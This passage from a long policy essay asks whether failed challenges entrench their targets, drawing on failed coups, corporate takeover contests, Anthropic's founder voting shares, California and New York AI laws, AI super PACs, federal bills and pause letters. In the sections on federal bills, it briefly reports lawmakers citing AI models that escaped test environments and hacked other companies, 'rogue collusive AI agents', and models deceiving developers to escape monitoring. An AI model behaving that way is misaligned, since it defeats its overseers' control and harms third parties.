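Failed assassination attempts are weak evidence about the effects of failed bills. The information theory doesn't explain why personal power fell after failed assassination attempts, so something else must have influenced the result. An assassin also threatens mainly the ruler, whereas a halt to data center construction would threaten jobs and share values throughout a company, which might rally staff more strongly. The result for civil wars is some evidence against this, because a civil war threatens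 a whole regime and rulers' personal power still didn't surge.

A more serious limit is that the personalism score measures only a ruler's power over his own allies. A regime could become much stronger against its citizens or foreign enemies while the score stayed the same. Supporters of a bill want to know whether its defeat gives companies more power over legislators and critics, and the score measures nothing comparable. The null result therefore suggests that a lost bill is unlikely to lead to purges and personal rule, but it has no bearing on whether companies will respond by spending on campaigns or promoting laws of their own.

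### Failed bids to remove company heads

Ordinary companies are a closer comparison to AI companies than dictatorships are. Outsiders often try to take control of a company and replace its managers. They may offer to buy its shares in a takeover bid or ask shareholders to elect different directors in a proxy contest. Many of these attempts fail, and economists have tracked what happened to the managers who survived them.

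Denis and Serrano (1996), in *Active investors and management turnover following unsuccessful control contests*, studied corporate control contests that failed between 1983 and 1989. Within two years, 34% of the targeted companies had changed their top manager, roughly double the ordinary rate of about 17% given by Liu (2016) in *The Disciplinary Role of Failed Takeover Attempts*. Failed coups, by contrast, are associated with stronger rulers.

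Liu's own study is newer and has a better comparison group. It covers 389 US companies that were targets of failed takeover attempts from 1985 to 2008, each paired with a company that was not a target but was similar in industry, size, past share performance and ratio of market to book value. In the two years after the attempt, 41% of the targets replaced their chief executives. The annual rate was 18% after the attempts, more than double the 8.8% in the same companies over the previous five years. Liu puts the likelihood of replacement at 21% above that of the matched companies. If that means percentage points, about 20% of the matched companies changed chief executive, which is close to the ordinary rate. Earlier studies of successful takeovers had found that more than 40% of chief executives lost their posts within two years, so the chief executives in Liu's sample were little safer after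 a failed bid than others had been after a successful one.

Some of this may be a selection effect, because bidders look for badly run companies, whose chief executives are at risk anyway. Matching on past share performance removes part of the problem, but a bidder may know about weaknesses that share prices don't yet reflect. Even so, with a replacement rate this high, selection is unlikely to be masking a large strengthening effect.

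In Denis and Serrano's sample, most management changes occurred at poorly performing companies in which an outside investor had acquired a large stake. The original bidder's return was not usually the cause. Without such an investor, managers typically kept their jobs, even if the company had done badly before the contest and they had damaged its value further to defend themselves. Liu likewise found that an active outside investor with more than 5% of the shares was 29% more likely to emerge at a target than at a matched company. A failed bid seems to alert other people to a weak manager, whom they remove if they can buy enough votes.

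Other managers survived by doing some of what the bidder had wanted. During the bids in Liu's sample, 23.7% of the targets announced a restructuring, compared with 9.5% of the matched companies over the same period. Targets that restructured were 17% less likely to replace their chief executives afterwards. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Revisiting the disciplinary role of failed takeover attempts*, describes failed bids as "wake-up calls", either for the managers or for others who can replace them.

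Safieddine and Titman (1999), in *Leverage and Corporate Performance*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at debt. Heavy borrowing after a failed bid limits what managers can spend, because the company must pay interest before it can spend money on anything else. It may also look like an attempt by managers to save their jobs by making the company less attractive to buyers. Their 1997 working paper, *Debt and Corporate Performance*, covers 573 failed takeovers. Fox (1998), in *Shares of Debt-Ridden Takeover Targets Perform Well*, dates these to between 1982 and 1991.

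On average, the targets took on significantly more debt. Those whose debt rose by more than the median amount cut investment and jobs, sold assets and increased their cash flow. Their shares did better than comparable ones over the next five years. Companies whose debt rose least, and which nobody later bought, had significantly negative returns. Safieddine and Titman conclude that debt kept companies independent by committing managers to the improvements a bidder would have made. Entrenchment is a somewhat better explanation for the companies that borrowed little and stayed independent, although poor returns alone don't prove it.

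Promises about safety may work the same way if someone outside the company can enforce them. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general resemble debt in this respect, because state officials can act if the company breaks them. A voluntary safety policy that the chief executive can rewrite doesn't bind anyone. The improvements in these studies included job cuts, so they didn't benefit everyone at the companies, though shareholders could ignore that.

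Directors may also suffer when shareholders challenge them. Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura collected every US proxy contest from 1996 to 2010. They used the chance timing of directors' elections to separate the effect of a contest from the effect of sitting on a troubled company's board. More than half of the boards were staggered, so only some of their directors faced election each year. At the same company, some directors faced the challenger's candidates while others were safe because their terms had not ended.

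In Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, directors who faced the vote later lost 58% more seats on other companies' boards than colleagues who did not. The averages in Fos (2013), *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests*, are 0.65 seats for directors who faced the vote and 0.44 for those who did not, a gap of only about 48%, so the 58% figure probably comes from an adjusted model. Directors whom shareholders voted out lost an average of 0.81 seats, while those who kept their seats lost 0.36, slightly fewer than the colleagues who faced no vote.

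Only the last comparison bears on failed attempts, and it gives no sign that surviving a vote harms a director more than belonging to a targeted board does. Survivors did slightly better, possibly because winning restores a reputation. But shareholders presumably keep the directors they think are best, and good directors would keep more of their other seats anyway. The design provides strong evidence that facing a contest harms directors on average, but much weaker evidence about the effect of winning one.

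Recent figures suggest that challenges by activist investors still put chief executives at risk. The governance data company Diligent found that 6% of the 823 chief executives who left US companies in 2025 did so within a year of an activist's demand, up from nearly 3% in 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 49 chief executives who left within a year of their company becoming a target. Neither source separates failed campaigns from successful ones or gives the rate at similar companies that activists left alone. Activists still lose most proxy contests outright, though the votes have become closer, according to *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy Contests* (2025), a study on the same forum.

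These studies suggest that Altman had good prospects after November 2023. His company's value was rising fast, and no outside investor could buy control of it, because the nonprofit appointed the directors. Microsoft, the most influential investor, wanted him back. *Performance Changes Following Top Management Dismissals* (Denis and Denis, 1995) found that forced resignations of top managers were rare and resulted more from outside pressure than from routine board oversight. At OpenAI, the outside pressure supported the chief executive against the board.

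An investor who buys into a badly run company after a failed takeover bid expects to make money by replacing its manager, and this pressure often removes chief executives who survived the bid. Nobody can expect to make money in the same way by slowing a successful AI company. Similar pressure is therefore likely to be missing when the complaint is that the company is moving too fast, unless a regulator, a court or a nonprofit owner supplies it. Although the research on failed takeovers is good evidence that surviving a challenge doesn't automatically entrench a chief executive, it gives little reason to expect that one who survives a challenge over safety will face a second.

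### Rules that make removal harder

Company heads can also protect themselves before anyone tries to remove them. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven founders collective control of most votes, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company published the details in a filing on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November.

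*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a structure with five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which gives no right to profits. A holding company owned by the founders has that share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

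Two of the other share classes have little or no say in ordinary votes. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N, which has votes only where the law requires them. Class E gives employees a vote on certain protections, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The remaining share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, one of them empty when the company filed. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust chooses four of the seven directors and can remove them, while the founders' share controls the other three seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that shortly before the listing, ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected a third director. The founders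 have therefore gained control of a seat that outside investors used to fill.

On paper, the four directors the trust chose could still dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, much as four of six directors dismissed Altman. But the trust may not run the company or set its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about how independent the trustees are.

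The founders are much better protected against investors. Even if every other Class A holder voted against them, they would win any ordinary vote on which most of the founders agreed. Outside investors therefore can't remove them the way they removed many managers after failed takeover bids in the 1980s. An investor who thought Anthropic was badly run could buy a large stake and still not elect a single director. This protection could help or hinder a slowdown, depending on whether the founders want one, since the investors they can ignore may well want faster development.

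Stokel-Walker compares Anthropic's arrangements with OpenAI's crisis three years earlier but doesn't claim that one led to the other. The trust can't be a response to the crisis, because Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the trust's special share to the company's Series C funding round, which closed in May 2023, before the crisis. The founders' share came later, but special voting rights are common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic justified the founders' share in its filing by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

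The filing also provides for the board to divide into three groups, with staggered three-year terms, once the founders' share is gone. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a challenger could replace only a third of the directors each year. Most large US companies now elect every director annually.

OpenAI's chief executive has no comparable block of votes. When the company agreed in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the events of November 2023 could in theory happen again. The foundation's safety committee can use its power over releases without dismissing anyone. But Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule that decision.

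## Failed AI bills and the political response to them

If failed bills strengthen the AI industry, they probably do so by prompting companies to organise politically, rather than through purges. A bill threatens companies that have rarely worked together in politics, so they hire lobbyists, find donors and agree on what they want in place of the bill. When the bill fails, they have no reason to disband, and their next campaign costs less because the staff and donors are already in place. They may then be able to block bills or win rules they favour, which they could not have done without the earlier threat.

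In this account, the companies organise in response to the threat, whether or not the bill fails. If it passed, they would have at least as much reason to organise, since they would want to repeal or override it. This slightly raises the chance of success that campaigners need for an attempt to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, with B = 10 and C = 2, that threshold was about 17%. If the industry's new organisation sets campaigners back by one extra unit only when they lose, C rises to 3 and the threshold to 3/13, or about 23%. If it sets them back by that unit either way, B also falls to 9 and the threshold is 25%.

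### SB 1047 and its opponents

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill on catastrophic AI risk to come close to becoming law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lacourt (2024) explained in *[US] Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* that developers would have had to test these systems and add safeguards to stop anyone from using them to wipe out the electric grid or help build chemical weapons.

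The final version of the bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and follow it. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

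Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Companies that let anyone download their models feared liability for what others did with modified copies. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government, and this became the industry's main argument over the next two years. But the industry was divided. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after Wiener made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose AI company would have had to comply, supported the bill.

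California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that the state would need safety protocols with enforceable consequences. After that, he would have found it awkward to veto a milder bill.

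### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report came out in June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a smaller bill he already had before the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes him promising to make AI development faster and more transparent. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

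| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Those training the largest models; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown must be possible | No requirement |
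| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the parts of SB 1047 that let outsiders see what a company is doing but dropped nearly all the parts that would have let the state stop it. It also reduced the penalties. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million for a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in roughly every ten minutes.

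In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version forbade companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's SB 53. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

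Illinois has since passed a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

SB 1047 probably made SB 53 more likely. The veto led to the expert report, and Wiener had learned from the fight which provisions the companies would spend money to defeat. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. The state laws also gave federal legislators something to copy. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with the laws in California and New York and lists only a few notable differences. One is that the federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident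 leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

A weak law can also do harm if legislators treat the subject as settled. The effect of SB 53 will depend heavily on its enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices about enforcement will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Still, campaigners for state regulation of AI had no such law before SB 1047 failed and had two within fifteen months, so the defeat did not entrench the industry as far as rules are concerned.

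### The industry's super PAC

The case for entrenchment is stronger when measured by money. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

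The network wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a single federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It told the Associated Press that it supports AI rules but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

Several of Leading the Future's donors had fought SB 1047, which partly supports the proposed mechanism. But the donors were probably reacting more to bills that could still become law than to that failed bill. The group appeared eleven months after the veto. In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed. In July, the US Senate had removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Wiener had expanded SB 53.

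AI companies also had a successful model to follow. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces their approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, opposing candidates who wanted stricter rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's main funders, so the firm already knew how to build a super PAC and could afford one. AI companies might well have copied Fairshake even if nobody had written SB 1047.

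The industry's political organising, which was supposed to entrench its side, led its opponents to form a well-funded super PAC network within months. That network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

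But Public First's main backer, Anthropic, is an AI company with its own interests to protect. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

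### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him, and he lost. His defeat seems to show that regulating AI will hurt a politician's career. During the campaign, Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators.

But more money was spent for Bores than against him. A week before the vote, Brown and colleagues reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million in his favour, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. The gap is wider in Stan's later totals, which are more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

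These sums total slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal election records for the two networks' combined spending on Bores. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of that, Public First spent about $13.2 million. On either set of figures, spending for him exceeded spending against him by at least 60%.

It is therefore hard to argue that Leading the Future's spending alone decided the result. The group's attacks may even have helped Bores at first, by turning a state legislator into a national example of an underdog facing heavy tech spending. They may also have hurt him in ways that later spending could not undo. We can't separate these effects by looking at a single race, and voters had other concerns. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) lists Israel and generational change alongside big tech among the issues that divided Democrats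 that night.

Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had also campaigned on AI safety, won. Leading the Future kept one critic out of Congress, but it did not get an industry ally elected instead. If the spending worked, it did so by frightening other politicians. That effect is difficult to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to propose.

### Crypto money and AI money in the midterms

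Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that, in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates. This finding mainly concerns cryptocurrency, which accounted for about $170 million of the total.

The crypto industry's largest loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. The rate was so high because most of its candidates were favourites. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

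AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's spending tracker. Most of this went to primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

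The AI networks had largely withdrawn before voters could reject them in November. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The super PACs did better in the primaries. White's *Election results*, a running tally, covers 88 seats where crypto or AI groups spent $133.8 million on primaries and runoffs. About 72% of that money was spent on the winning side. Some of it went toward candidates who were likely to win anyway, but outside money may have more effect in primaries because they draw fewer voters and less attention than general elections.

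Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White writes that the crypto and AI groups don't accept that they lost. Neither account fits the results very well. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in close races lost, including most of those backed by Public First and most of those backed by Leading the Future. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a swing against Republicans explains why both networks' Republican candidates lost. A revolt against deregulation would have spared the ones Public First supported.

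Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about AI because they carry no party label. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, but they may have been thinking mostly of electricity bills and the local landscape. Their opposition to data centers also does not necessarily mean they support testing models.

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, a fifth of what it started with, but either Andreessen or Horowitz could more than double the remaining sum by repeating his earlier gift. The organisation has survived, as the mechanism predicts, but it has not yet won the preemption law it wants.

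### Did failed preemption strengthen the regulators?

The industry and its allies have also made failed attempts. If losing strengthens the other side, these should have helped supporters of regulation.

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. To get round it, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* recounts. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

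The almost unanimous vote overstated opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Once senators knew the ban would fail, they had little reason to go on record supporting it.

By November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the order gave the industry less than Congress could have.

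Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act three months after that. Neither law would have been worth much if the ban had passed, but its failure gave the states no more freedom to legislate than they would have had if nobody had proposed it. Wiener's SB 53 followed the recommendations of Newsom's experts, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before the Senate voted.

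The attempts may also have helped regulators by giving a common cause to people who agree on little else. Some conservative Republicans opposed the 2025 ban because they wanted states to be able to protect children or govern themselves. In September 2026, a coalition wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards and the preservation of state laws. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), has signatories ranging from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the progressive groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action.

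Supporters of preemption have also had to offer more in return with each proposal. The 2025 ban would have lasted ten years without replacing state laws with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed three years of preemption as part of a federal framework (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

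The earlier defeats partly explain this, since they showed that preemption would not pass alone. The state laws also mattered, because members of Congress from California or New York who supported preemption could now be accused of abolishing real protections. SB 1047 therefore played a small, indirect part, as its failure led to SB 53, which made preemption harder to pass. But by September the sponsors of federal bills were also responding to the events of the summer.

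### The federal bills of December 2026

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium on data centers was one of many AI proposals that stalled in 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. In the Senate, Sanders was by then calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Republicans Josh Hawley and John Kennedy had their own proposals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of these Senate proposals had a date for a vote.

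Nine months after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the moratorium, the bills in Congress are stricter than they were in March. Leicht had expected the moratorium's failure to make the environment for AI policy worse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

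Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, a requirement that could amount to a ban on fully automated research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to take effect.

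Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before each release. In effect, it would put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

Several of these provisions closely resemble ones that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release unreasonably dangerous models and required outside audits. Wiener dropped both provisions to get SB 53 passed, and both are now back at the federal level, sometimes in a stronger form. Politicians evidently did not think the veto had discredited the ideas.

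### Incidents, data centers and the election

The sponsors mainly attribute their bills to the dangerous behaviour of AI systems in 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which fits the July attack on Hugging Face, and Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The timing supports their explanation, though politicians don't always give their real reasons. A safety group quoted by Roll Call said the June draft, which came before the attack, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The September draft came after the attack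 and included the power to block models.

Incidents are a weaker explanation for why preemption disappeared. It was still in the Senate draft two months after the attack, but it was gone from all three bills after the November elections. On 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Democrats, who would soon control Congress, no longer needed to give up state laws in exchange for Republican support just to get a bill to the floor.

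The FRONTIER Act had more Republican support in its original form. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and its cosponsors included Trahan and another Republican, Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

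Opposition to data centers probably affected the bills mainly through the election. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that voters' anger about data centers helped Democrats win key races. That anger also made AI companies unpopular allies for politicians in either party. But the bills are about testing and releasing models, and a Congress reacting only to data centers would have written rules about land, water and electricity. The moratorium, which did address data centers directly, made no progress.

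Little of this change depends on whether earlier bills failed. The July attack would have alarmed Congress even without SB 1047, and voters would have disliked data centers even without Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The failed bills contributed more modestly, by leaving behind legislators who knew the subject, wording that had already been tested, and state laws to defend. This let Congress move from alarm to detailed proposals within months.

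Leading the Future was the industry's equivalent, and it may yet have more effect than it did in 2026. Transformer's reporters expect AI groups to spend far more on the 2028 elections than they did on the midterms. The three federal bills will lapse in January along with the moratorium unless Congress passes them in the next few weeks. Their sponsors can reintroduce them under Democratic leadership, but the bills will probably need sixty votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI.

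## Failed calls for a pause: lost credibility or a wider debate

People who publish an open letter can't compel anyone to act on it. If the letter fails, they mainly risk losing credibility, though they may still have persuaded the public to take the subject more seriously. Two large public appeals to stop developing more capable AI, made in March 2023 and October 2025, are old enough to judge.

### The six-month pause of 2023

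The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not call for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market.

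The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included the modern AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

No leading company paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July. In December, Google announced Gemini and said its largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March.

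The letter also asked governments for several other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Governments acted on some of these. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November and set up an institute to study the risks. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December.

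Not all of this lasted or satisfied the people who wanted it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. David Krueger, who helped establish the British institute, has since dismissed many of the methods as "silly", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*.

It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the governments' response. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and would have drawn their attention anyway. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed that one, which did not call for a pause.

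Polls can't isolate the letter's effect either. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter was published between the two surveys, but that period also included ChatGPT's first eight months of mass use. The failure of the call for a pause didn't reassure people, since the figure was still 50% in 2025.

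### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the same institute published a stronger demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories were politically much more varied. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

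The statement had more than 50,000 signatures soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and later passed 134,000, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Signing a web page takes almost no effort, so this is poor evidence of how strongly people feel. But the failure of the first appeal didn't prevent the institute from finding prominent people to sign a second.

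The institute released a US poll with the statement. Of those polled, 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the 95% includes people with no opinion, and those who reject the status quo may want many different things. The poll also can't show the statement's effect, since the institute had the results before it published the statement.

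The signatories set no deadline. More than a year later, no country has adopted the prohibition, though Bernie Sanders has taken up the demand in the Senate. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, described the demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The federal bills of December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models would partly meet the demand as Russell described it.

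### When warnings don't come true

Campaigners may lose credibility if they ask for an emergency halt, nobody halts, and no disaster follows. How much credibility they should lose depends on what people think they predicted.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the campaigners understand the danger or that there is no danger. If the campaigners said there was a 5% chance of catastrophe within a year, a year without one should reduce the listener's confidence in them only from 50% to about 49%. If the listener thought they had said 90%, that confidence should fall to about 9%.

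The 2023 letter gave no date for a catastrophe, but people could easily infer one from its urgency. Landau-Taylor observes that the most careful thinkers in the movement avoid firm predictions, while many of their followers expect AI to take over within a few years. When the followers' dates pass, the public may not distinguish between the two groups.

Amodei's complaint about the extreme voices of 2023 and 2024 is evidence that the campaigners lost standing with some influential people. But the loss was not permanent, since Amodei was himself calling for slower development two months after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An early warning can look foolish for three years and then look much better, but campaigners cannot control when that happens.

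### When people believe the warning

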